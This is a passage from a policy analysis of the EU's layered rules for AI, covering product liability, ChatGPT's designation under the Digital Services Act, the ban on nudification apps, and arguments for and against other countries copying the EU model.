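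She has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although the evidence about the model is on the company's servers. The directive deals with this in two ways. First, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the results of its tests on medical questions. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Second, the court presumes that the product is defective in any of these cases:

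- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Another presumption, likely to be important for AI, applies when proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

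The presumption about safety requirements connects liability law to the AI Act. If a hiring or medical system breaches the Act's high-risk requirements, an injured person may be able to use the breach to have the system presumed defective. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models less clearly contains "product safety requirements" in this sense, because it mostly requires providers to test, document and report. A country that copied the liability directive without any product rules for AI would have few requirements whose breach could trigger the presumption.

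#### Recoverable losses and defences

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The woman could recover her medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain if French law allows it. The contract cannot take these rights away. She must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally within ten years of the product going on the market.

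Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim under this directive. Someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's investment advice therefore cannot use it to seek compensation, and neither can a job applicant rejected by biased software. Both must rely on national law or other EU rules.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. That defence fails if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. This matters for chatbots because their developers keep control of them long after launch.

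Developers of frontier models will probably make more use of the "development risk" defence. A company is not liable if it proves that, while it controlled the product, nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Researchers still find unexpected behaviour in models months after release, so a developer will sometimes have a good case. Member states may exclude the defence for specific categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest, so in principle one could exclude it for frontier AI.

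#### The proposal the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and prove that someone's carelessness had led to the harmful output. These claims could have covered people and losses that product liability does not, such as a job applicant suing an employer over biased software. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims over AI therefore remain a matter for 27 national legal systems, and a country that wants to copy EU liability law for AI can copy only its product liability rules.

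### Harms too diffuse or too large for a lawsuit

The woman in Lyon has one injury and one likely culprit, but product liability law works much less well for some of the harms people associate with frontier AI than it does for a case like hers.

If a chatbot gradually made millions of people less able to tell true news from false, none of them would have a claim, however serious the total effect, because none would have a physical injury or a damaged possession. A user with a medically recognised psychological illness can sue. But depression usually has several possible causes, and the user would still have to show that the chatbot was a likely one. Representative actions would spread the cost of such cases but would not make the cause any easier to prove.

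Suppose criminals use a frontier model to write malware that disables a group of hospitals, and 5,000 patients die. The families could seek compensation for the deaths under the Product Liability Directive, and the criminals' role would not reduce the developer's liability. But the families would have to show that giving this help made the model defective. They could argue that the misuse was foreseeable, since under the AI Act's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models should consider offensive cyber capabilities. They would also have to show that the help contributed to the deaths, which would be hard if the criminals could have written the malware without it. The hospitals could not claim for their ruined equipment under the directive, because only natural persons are entitled to compensation.

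Even if the families won, the developer might not be able to pay them in full. If a court awarded €1 million for each death, the total would be €5 billion, and a developer with assets of €2 billion could pay only 40 cents in the euro. The directive sets no cap on liability, but it does not require developers to carry insurance. It only allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. A developer's limited assets also weaken liability as a deterrent, because a company that can lose at most €2 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a €50 billion disaster than a €5 billion one.

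The manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer could qualify for this exemption if its model caused damage in Europe while the developer was still testing it in California, and the victims would then have to rely on other laws.

### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

Liability law responds to damage that has already happened, whereas the strictest part of the Digital Services Act requires large services to assess risks before they cause harm. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* sets out the main steps. The company must first identify and assess systemic risks, meaning risks to society, from the service's design, functioning and use. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and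 physical or mental health. The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it identifies.

An independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year. The company must also have a compliance department separate from the rest of its operations and give regulators data on request.

The risk assessment is annual too, but a new one is due before the company introduces any function likely to have a critical effect on these risks. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), this will probably be demanding for AI companies, which update their models and features often and have little guidance to follow. If every new model counts as critical, the company will have to assess the risks before each release, but if few updates count, a chatbot could change a great deal between assessments.

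Outside researchers provide another check. Those vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others may study whatever is publicly accessible. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives the example of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using its access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask similar questions about ChatGPT. However, access has been slow to develop. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025.

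### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service to come under these duties. OpenAI had reported that 159.1 million people a month used ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's figure is higher than the one Microsoft reports for Bing and less than half the one for Google Search.

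The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". Some news reports gave earlier dates. For example, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November. Under the Commission's deadline, OpenAI does not have to comply yet, so nobody can judge how well the duties work for a chatbot.

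The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits the second half of this definition when it searches the web and writes up what it finds. It fits less well when it answers from its training alone, because it is then not helping users find other people's content. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and leaves open how far the Act's duties extend to ordinary chat.

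Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the Brussels consultancy AWO, had proposed this kind of designation three years earlier. They point out that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They think the risk assessment could cover ordinary chat as one of the "related systems" it must include. In their view, it may even cover the design and training of the underlying model, since these affect which sources ChatGPT selects and cites.

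The Italian DeepSeek case produced an argument against such a broad reading. Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, considered DeepSeek's service an intermediary under the Digital Services Act and reserved the right to act under that law. AGCM disagreed, noting that users can switch off DeepSeek's search function and the chatbot then answers without consulting any website. It added that even a search engine is not automatically an intermediary. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) offers another basis for treating a chatbot as an intermediary, arguing that it hosts content because it stores its users' feedback. This argument is rather strained, because some online services that nobody would call hosts also store feedback. The Commission's position is easier to defend for web search than for the rest of ChatGPT.

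The answer affects how much of the chatbot the audits cover. A narrow reading would include slanted summaries of election news but could leave out a long conversation that encourages a teenager to harm himself, although minors and mental health are both on the list of risks. The two Italian authorities also gave DeepSeek different answers about which law applied to it. The *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from the DMA High Level Group of EU digital regulators, lists inconsistent AI terminology and the need for consistent enforcement among the most pressing problems where these laws overlap.

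### Two laws against "nudification" apps

On 2 December 2026 the Commission used the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against the same abuse. That day a ban added to the AI Act in the July amendments began to apply to AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* traces the ban to the outcry early in the year over such images generated by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

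No one may now place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it in the EU. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban, which carries the AI Act's highest fines. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

A ban on the product works best when the authorities can find the developer. Many "nudification" apps come from small companies that could disappear and return under another name. But their customers usually find the apps through an app store or a search engine. The Commission therefore sent questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the same day. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. These requests do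 not imply that any company has broken the law, though they can lead to an investigation and fines.

The Commission had already sent Apple and Google similar questions in October 2025, before the new ban, as The Standard's *EU grills Apple, Snapchat, YouTube over risks to children* reported. But the ban makes the questions harder to avoid, because an app store that could once argue about whether an app was harmful enough to remove now has to explain why it offers an illegal product.

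Consumer and product liability law add less here. Consumer law protects the app's customers, but the victim has usually never dealt with the company. Consumer law also forbids traders from giving the impression that an illegal product is legal, so a consumer authority could act against the app's advertising. Product liability law protects bystanders as well as buyers. A victim might have a claim if she has a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for the invasion of her privacy alone. She would also have to persuade a court that the app is defective even though it does what its maker intended.

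The arrangement suits this abuse because lawmakers could specify the forbidden output and most customers come through a few large companies, but neither is true of the most serious frontier risks.

### How far the layers reach into frontier risk

Consumer law can affect frontier risk only through what a company tells its customers. If a developer claimed to have safeguards it did not have, a consumer authority could treat the claim as misleading. But the authority could not stop a company from selling a dangerous model that it described honestly.

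The Digital Services Act is better suited to harms that grow with the size of the audience. If ChatGPT gave slanted answers about the candidates in an election, no voter would have a liability claim, but OpenAI would have to assess and reduce the risk, at least for answers that draw on web search. However, investigations usually take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog, so a decision could arrive long after the vote.

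The platform rules may not reach a model that helps a few people make a biological weapon. Its developer might sell access only to businesses and have no public service large enough to be designated. Even for ChatGPT, where the risks to assess include public security and health, the designation applies to the service rather than the model. The same model might also be available to other companies through a programming interface, which a review of the search service could easily miss.

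The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk are the ones that address this danger directly, before anyone is hurt. Under Recital 118 of the Act, when a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, the provider's compliance with the Digital Services Act normally counts as compliance with the corresponding duties in the AI Act, except for significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A developer therefore could not use an audit of its search function to show that it had dealt with the risk of biological weapons.

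## The case for using the EU model as a template

Supporters of the EU model may predict that its rules will spread, recommend copying them, or both. The best-known work mainly makes the prediction. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, explains how market forces spread EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied her theory to the Commission's draft of the AI Act and concluded that parts of it would probably spread. They suggest that foreign governments may want to take part in the EU's lawmaking, which is different from advising them to copy the result. Bradford comes closer to a recommendation in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, she thinks the EU's rights-based approach serves citizens' needs and expects it to prevail over the American one among democracies.

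The arguments for copying are more practical and mostly concern cost and expertise. Some of them could hold even if the prediction proved wrong.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that companies follow EU rules worldwide, often reluctantly, when five conditions hold. Frontier models meet some of these conditions better than others.

The jurisdiction needs a large market. The EU has about 450 million people, and frontier developers already have many users there. Many of these users pay nothing, so the EU's share of a developer's users may overstate its share of the profits. Even so, few developers would readily leave the market.

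It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and powers to write and enforce workable rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. In some, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Sending questions is a modest test of capacity, however, and the office has not yet won a serious dispute with a frontier developer.

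The EU's rules must be strict to serve as a benchmark for companies, because a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere. The EU has weakened its position on high-risk systems by postponing the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, Washington Examiner). The duties for frontier models already apply. But *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), from the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, points out that other countries now offer rival templates, some of them stricter, which gives companies less reason to treat the AI Act as their benchmark.

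Bradford's fourth condition is that the rules apply to "inelastic" targets, meaning ones that cannot easily move away. A bank can shift its trading from Paris to New York, but its European customers stay where they are. A frontier developer gains little by moving its training to Texas, because the AI Act's duties depend on supplying the EU market. It can release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, but the model must still comply when it launches. An opinion piece from the FII Institute cites a survey of technology firms in which 60% reported delayed access to frontier models. This is weak evidence about the AI Act's effects, since developers also delay launches for commercial reasons.

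Finally, the company's product or conduct must be "non-divisible", meaning that the company cannot legally, technically or profitably keep different standards in different markets. A frontier developer can split some parts of its product by country very easily and others hardly at all, so this condition largely determines which EU duties spread.

### When one version costs less than two

Siegmann and Anderljung treat divisibility as a comparison of costs. Suppose a company has decided to sell in Europe and must therefore build a version that complies with EU law. It can offer that version everywhere, or it can keep a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. A second version costs money to build, test and maintain. Offering the EU version everywhere may cost money too, for instance if customers elsewhere find it slower or less useful. The company will offer one version worldwide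 if:

cost of keeping a second version > cost of using the EU version everywhere

A company pays for the EU version whether it sells that version everywhere or makes a second one for other markets, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. A second version costs the most when the company must change a fundamental feature early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". The company then has to maintain two sets of technology.

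Suppose the Californian company from the earlier examples makes two changes for Europe. It retrains its model to refuse help with cyberattacks, and it adds a permanent warning below the chat box that the model can make errors. The figures in this table are invented.

| Yearly cost, € million (invented) | Retraining the model | Warning in the chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Making the EU version, paid in either case | 30 | 0.5 |
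| Keeping a second version for other countries | 100 | 1 |
| Using the EU version everywhere | 40 | 20 |
| Total with one version | 70 | 20.5 |
| Total with two versions | 130 | 1.5 |

Using the more cautious model everywhere loses the company €40 million in profit from customers who dislike its refusals, but this is still €60 million cheaper than training, testing and hosting a second model. Showing the warning to everyone would put off users and cost €20 million, whereas the company can hide it outside Europe with a simple location check. A user in Brazil therefore gets the safer model without the warning.

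A different design could reverse either result. If the company blocked dangerous requests with a separate filter in front of the model, it might be able to switch the filter off outside Europe for €5 million, less than the €40 million it would lose by keeping it on. The safeguard would then apply only in Europe. And if hardly anyone minded the warning, the company would skip the location check and show it everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung see a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content will spread because removing them outside Europe could look dishonest.

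By this reasoning, several duties for frontier models seem likely to spread beyond the EU. A developer has little to gain from protecting a model's parameters only in its European data centres, since a thief could copy them from a data centre elsewhere. A developer that tests a model for Europe can use the results in every other country where it sells the same model. People in Brazil can read a published summary of training data as easily as people in France.

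By contrast, a company can easily limit a complaints procedure or a purchase confirmation to European users. It can also withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that much of the Digital Services Act would spread, although they thought its disclosure duties might if the disclosed information did not badly hurt the company. Frontier developers may therefore apply more of the AI Act worldwide than of the EU's consumer or platform rules.

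Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before the AI Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. They expected the high-risk rules to spread beyond the EU for products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also thought developers of large general models might follow EU requirements so that their customers' products would comply by default.

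Others expected less. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted that parts of the Act would affect world markets but that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive standard. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) found the effect less apparent for AI than for online shopping and social media. The Brussels Times opinion piece *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is more hopeful about the AI Act but concedes that some American companies responded to earlier EU rules by making Europe-only versions of their products.

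### Why a government might copy

Even if the Brussels effect is strong, Brazil would have a reason to pass its own law, which would oblige the Californian company to give Brazilians the safer model. Relying on the company's choice would save Brazil the work of legislating, but the company could withdraw that model as soon as a second version became cheaper, and Brazil's regulator would have no power to stop it or to demand the test results.

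Complying with such a law would also cost companies little, because they already hold much of the evidence. If Brazil asked a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice for the model report it already sends to the AI Office, the company would have to do little more than send another copy. The company would have to run additional tests if Brazil designed its own, and Brazil would need experts to judge the results.

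A country with similar rules but few experts could use the AI Office's guidance and watch which companies it investigates and why. On the day the AI Office's enforcement powers began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* compared the training-data summaries of many providers. A regulator elsewhere could start from that public comparison. The regulator could rely much less on the EU for safety testing, because the important documents contain trade secrets and security details that the AI Office cannot simply pass on.

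The United Kingdom is a partial example of a country outside the EU applying EU-derived law to frontier developers. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*, the British data protection regulator obtained commitments from ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, to improve how they handle personal data. It relied mainly on the UK GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The regulator did not need a new AI law, but it had experienced staff and oversaw a large market, advantages that a country copying the EU's rules might lack.

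Another argument for the template is that its layers deal with different harms. The law that could compensate the woman in Lyon does not make a developer test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons. A country that already has working consumer and liability law would not need to copy every layer. It could add duties for frontier developers and check whether its existing laws cover software.

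Common rules also lower costs for companies that sell in several countries. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* notes that California's transparency rules closely resemble those in the AI Act, and advises companies to build compliance programmes that work worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung expect the benefits of common rules to influence governments too. A country that trades heavily with the EU would create friction by adopting incompatible rules, while compatible ones would add little to what its exporters already do. The savings go mostly to large companies with European customers. A start-up that sells only in Brazil would bear the full cost of EU-style rules and gain nothing from their similarity to the EU's.

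### Shared evidence instead of shared statutes

A country might get much of this benefit without copying the AI Act. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that Europe's influence depends less on its headline prohibitions than on making its requirements for testing, documentation and incident reporting standardised and affordable. If one set of evidence satisfied many regulators, companies would rather prepare that than a separate set for each country, whether or not those countries had similar laws.

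The three requirements work best together. Suppose the Californian company's testers find that its model gives no useful help with attacks on hospital computers, and the company records this in its model report. Six months later, criminals use the model in such an attack, and the company files an incident report. The testers can now see that their method missed something and fix the method. If they share the correction, testers in Japan and Canada can improve their methods too.

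For this to work across borders, a regulator must be able to understand tests it did not order. Christoph proposes a standard summary that would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. An Australian regulator could then judge the results against Australia's own risk threshold, which could be stricter than the EU's, without repeating the work.

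According to Christoph, methods for evaluating models are changing faster than the standards needed to compare results, qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and the criteria for a serious incident are still partly unclear. An international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include the EU, Kenya, Singapore, Japan and the United States, is already working on common methods. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a reporting template before enforcement began in August 2026.

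The argument applies best to countries that import AI. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer to pay for domestic testing, because this trains local experts. For an importer, Christoph's proposal may be the most practical part of the case for the EU model, because it needs only a legal power to ask for the reports and a few people able to read them. It does not require risk tiers, notified bodies or CE marks.

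### How many companies cite the AI Act

The main statistical evidence that the AI Act's influence is spreading comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study of disclosures by 2,972 companies in 11 sectors worldwide. A later analysis of the data, described in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (which gives the total as 2,973), found that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation took this as evidence of a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but visible where companies have market reasons to follow EU rules.

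Only 13% of the companies said that they followed any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the AI Act. That is about 7% of the sample, or roughly 205 companies. Of these, 47%, or about 96 companies, are outside the EU, which is 3% of all the companies in the study.

Supporters of the template can still point out that companies cited the Act more often than its rivals. Among companies that cited a framework, 12% named the American standards agency NIST's risk management framework and 10% named international ISO/IEC standards. American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, although the United States has no general federal AI law.

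Hajdari's article opens by saying that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Having headquarters outside the EU doesn't establish this, since the Act also binds foreign suppliers to the EU market and, as Slaughter and May point out, some companies whose systems only produce output for use there. An American company may cite the Act simply because it has to comply in Germany, regardless of how the company protects customers elsewhere.

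Citing the Act does not mean complying with it, either. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's researchers used a language model to extract information from public documents, had people spot-check at least 10% of the sample and invited companies to correct their entries. This method can show what a company says about itself, but not how it tests or runs its AI. The foundation and UNESCO themselves warn that committing to a framework does not guarantee strong governance. Hajdari reports that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

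The sample also provides little evidence about frontier developers. It includes mines, power companies and property firms, and most companies in it use AI without building frontier models. AI Accountability Lab's comparison is more informative about developers, because the Lab looked for a document that the Act requires. It found that 20 summaries were missing and that some of the published ones lacked information.

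### Learning instead of market pressure

Crum offers another explanation of how EU rules might influence other countries, based on the theory of "experimentalist governance". The scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed this theory for problems that many governments share but none knows how to solve. Each government tries its own approach, watches what happens elsewhere and copies the parts that seem to work, and none sets the rules for the rest. Their laws may become more alike over time, or stay different because their circumstances differ.

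Crum thinks that this fits AI better than the Brussels effect does. Data protection law could build on established ideas about privacy, whereas regulators are still unsure what the main risks of AI are. Companies may also want some regulation because it makes customers trust their products. And unlike much of the internet economy, the AI market may not end up in the hands of a few large companies. Crum adds that the Act is largely procedural and open-ended, which suits a law that its makers expect to revise. These are judgments about what is likely, since Crum wrote in 2025, when it was too early to measure the Act's effects.

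The two theories are points on a spectrum, and both could be partly right. A foreign law that resembles the AI Act does not help to choose between them, because market pressure and learning could each produce one. Other observations would be more useful:

- If market pressure is at work, companies should change their products first and then lobby their own governments for similar laws. If governments are learning from one another, officials may copy a rule before any company asks for it.
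- Market pressure should be strongest in countries and industries that sell heavily to the EU. Learning should depend more on whether governments face similar problems, even if they trade little with Europe.
- Under the Brussels effect, rules travel mainly outwards from the EU. With mutual learning, the EU should also change its own rules because of results in places such as California or Japan.
- Governments that learn should leave out the parts of the AI Act that have worked badly. Companies under market pressure have to follow those parts too.

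In *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, Kamath and Teevan recommend that the EU develop standards with India, Brazil and Japan. Other countries would then have a say in the template before adopting it.

The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules may provide an early test of why others follow them. If companies outside Europe were preparing for the rules only to keep their access to the EU market, many will probably now slow down. A government that copied the rules because it thought they were good would have less reason to delay its own, unless it took the postponement as a sign that the rules were unworkable.

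According to AI, Law, and Otter Things, some foreign lawmakers have used EU law to answer claims that regulation is impossible, arguing that companies that comply in Europe could also comply in the lawmakers' own countries. The newsletter now expects opponents to reply that Europe tried strict rules and regretted them. That would be a poor lesson, because the EU postponed most of the stricter duties before anyone could see how they worked.

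## The case that the model is too European and too costly to copy

Critics object that the EU's rules depend on European institutions and would cost smaller countries too much to copy. Lawyers debated whether laws can move between countries long before anyone regulated AI, and their theories help to show which parts of the layered model other countries could adopt.

### What happens to a law when it moves

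The legal historian Alan Watson believed that laws move easily between societies. He found that societies with very different economies had borrowed one another's rules for centuries, and he considered borrowing the main source of legal change. Teubner explains in *Legal Irritants* (1998) that, in Watson's view, lawyers argue from authority and would rather import an existing rule than invent one. Watson adds in *From Legal Transplants to Legal Formants* that Western governments took little interest in making law for most of history, which would have let lawyers borrow without much interference.

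Watson's account fits the AI Act poorly because governments took a great deal of interest in the Act. His best evidence also comes from private law, which covers dealings between individuals, such as contracts. Teubner cites research on the American Revolution that broadly supports Watson on private law but contradicts him on public law. Watson's history is therefore more encouraging for a country that wants to adopt the EU's rules on contracts and product liability than for one that wants to adopt the AI Act or the Digital Services Act.

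In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) proposed a test of how easily a legal rule can be moved from one country to another. He placed rules on a scale from a carburettor, which a mechanic can move to another car and expect to work, to a kidney, which a new body may reject. A rule's position depends mainly on how closely it is tied to the distribution of power in its home country, including the power of organised groups such as employers, trade unions and professions.

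Kahn-Freund's example comes from commercial law. Britain accepted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that accompany goods at sea, but refused to sign conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques. Both subjects are technical, and he traced the difference to Britain's lawyers, who were attached to their own statute of 1882 and to the principle that nobody can make a forgery valid.

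By this test, product liability is fairly close to the carburettor. Kahn-Freund observed that accidents at work and on the road are much the same everywhere, so countries discuss the same problems of producers' liability. The AI Act's technical standards and Code of Practice are closer to the kidney, because their content depends on which companies and public interest groups take part and how much influence each has.

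Pierre Legrand, a scholar of comparative law, went further and called legal transplants impossible. He argued that a country can copy the words of a foreign rule, but its lawyers will read them through their own habits of thought. In a passage that Teubner quotes, Legrand concludes that a rule's meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". Teubner replies that Western countries have often borrowed institutions quickly and smoothly, and that Legrand offers rather little evidence for such a sweeping claim.

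Teubner prefers to call an imported rule a "legal irritant". The rule sets off changes in the law around it, and lawyers give the rule itself a new meaning as this happens. His example is the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, which brought the test of "good faith" into British law.

In Germany, judges and law professors had spent much of the twentieth century turning good faith into an elaborate system. Judges could use it to add duties to a contract, limit the rights in it or rewrite it after a great social upheaval. English judges distrusted the idea, and in 1992 they rejected a duty to negotiate in good faith as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner predicted that English judges would never build the German system, and would instead develop separate rules for common relationships such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient. If he was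 right, the directive would create a new difference between European laws, although it was meant to bring them together.

He also expected good faith to change English contract law more deeply in the long run, and the record on this is mixed. The good-faith wording is still part of British consumer law, even after Brexit, but English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts, and the concept has survived mostly within the field the directive covered.

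The AI Act uses many open-ended terms, such as "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy. In the EU, technical standards, official guidance and eventually the Court of Justice will determine what these mean. A court elsewhere might instead apply its own negligence law and ask what a careful developer would have done, so it could reach a different verdict on the same model. However, Almada notes that foreign courts sometimes treat the Court of Justice's rulings as persuasive when they interpret their own laws.

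### The institutions behind the text

Almada argues that the AI Act is hard to copy mainly because it relies on institutions particular to the EU and reflects European political compromises. The first obstacle varies greatly between the layers.

| Layer | What the EU rules rely on | What a copying country would need |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | European standards bodies, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities in 27 member states | Standards of its own or a decision to accept foreign ones; qualified assessors; inspectors who can understand a technical file |
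| General-purpose models | The AI Office, a panel of scientists and the Code of Practice | A central office able to evaluate models; a code of its own or acceptance of the EU's |
| Consumer law | Consumer authorities, courts that can strike out unfair terms, and associations that can sue for a group | Often little that is new, apart from group actions |
| Product liability | Courts that can order disclosure while protecting trade secrets; an importer or representative to sue | A definition of "product" that includes software; rules on disclosure; a local party to sue |
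| Platform law | The Commission, national regulators, private auditors and approved researchers | A regulator that the government cannot easily direct, auditors, and a new size threshold |

The Court of Justice sits above all these bodies and gives EU law one final interpretation for all 27 countries. A country that copies the rules can rely on its own highest court to interpret them, but that court's rulings will not keep its law in line with the EU's.

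Some of the text would not work if another country copied it word for word. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population, and no service in a country of 30 million people could reach it. Lawmakers can easily change the number, but they first have to notice that it represents a share of the population.

Companies would also gain less from following the high-risk rules in a country that adopted them alone. In the EU, one conformity assessment gives a company access to 27 national markets, but if Chile adopted the procedure on its own, an assessment of similar length would give access only to Chile's. Standards committees need engineers from companies that make the product, and a country that imports nearly all its AI has few local companies that could send them.

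The second obstacle is political. Almada writes that the dispute over general-purpose models nearly stopped the AI Act from passing, because France and Germany in particular did not want to hold back their own start-ups. A country without such start-ups would be copying the resulting compromise without having the reason for it. According to Almada, the choice of high-risk uses also reflects political judgement and follows no particular method. The writing of standards has a European slant too. He notes that one of Europe's own standards organisations was excluded because of the involvement of companies from outside the EU.

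Every country's laws contain bargains. Local lawmakers usually know what they gave up and to whom, and they can reopen the question, though a local bargain is not always better. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, distinguishes deliberate resistance from "friction". A government facing friction may want the Act but lack the technical and legal experts to apply it. A government that resists may have the experts but refuse because companies lobby against the Act or because it wants digital rules of its own. Training and money could help the first government but would not persuade the second.

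### How a safety law handles rights

With the legal scholar Anca Radu, Almada has developed the argument that the AI Act's gaps in protecting fundamental rights would spread along with it. They call this a "Brussels side-effect", and their explanation begins with how product safety law treats risk:

risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

Suppose a lift door has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an injury that costs €200,000. The expected harm is €2 a year, so a better sensor that removes the danger for €1 a year is worth buying. Engineers can argue about the figures but agree on what they are measuring.

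Hiring software that rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men has no such agreed measure of harm. Each rejection may also look minor, but together they could keep women out of a profession. Almada and Radu argue that the formula handles both problems badly, because some aspects of rights are hard to measure and some serious harms build up from many small ones. Private standards bodies also fill in the Act's details through technical discussions that are hard for the public to follow.

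Copying spreads this weakness in two ways. Companies that follow EU standards worldwide, and their customers, may believe that compliance is enough to protect rights, and so pay less attention to what the standards leave out. Governments short of experts may copy the Act's gaps along with the rest. Almada and Radu also feared that if the EU pressed other countries to model an international treaty on the AI Act, it would lose a chance to use the treaty to repair those gaps.

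Other countries can improve on the EU's rules. A national parliament needs no market justification for its laws, so it can add a right to an explanation, a right to human review or a claim for damages. Almada and Radu accept this, so they think the side effect is less likely to spread through legislation than through company practice. Almada points to Brazil's AI bill, which puts more emphasis on individual rights than the EU's Act does. The side effect is therefore a good argument against copying the high-risk rules unchanged, but a weak one against using them as a starting point.

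It is also weaker against the chapter on general-purpose models. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm is physical and fits the formula well enough in principle, but nobody has reliable figures for its likelihood.

### The text without the market

A country can copy the EU's rules in an afternoon, but it cannot copy the market of some 450 million people that gives developers a reason to comply. Elsewhere, a developer will compare two amounts and stay if:

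profit in the country > extra cost of complying there + expected fines

Suppose that the Californian company from the earlier examples makes a yearly profit of €4 per inhabitant wherever it operates, and that a law modelled on the AI Act costs it €25 million a year in tests, documents and staff. The figures are invented. The company earns €1.8 billion in the EU, so compliance takes about 1.4% of its profit there. In a country of 5 million people it earns €20 million, so compliance would turn its profit into a loss, and it would probably withdraw.

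The result depends on how much work the country adds to what the company already does. If its regulator accepted the documents prepared for the EU and asked for only €2 million of extra work, the company would still make €18 million and would probably stay. A small country is therefore less likely to drive companies away by copying EU duties than by inventing its own, an advantage of the template that critics tend to overlook.

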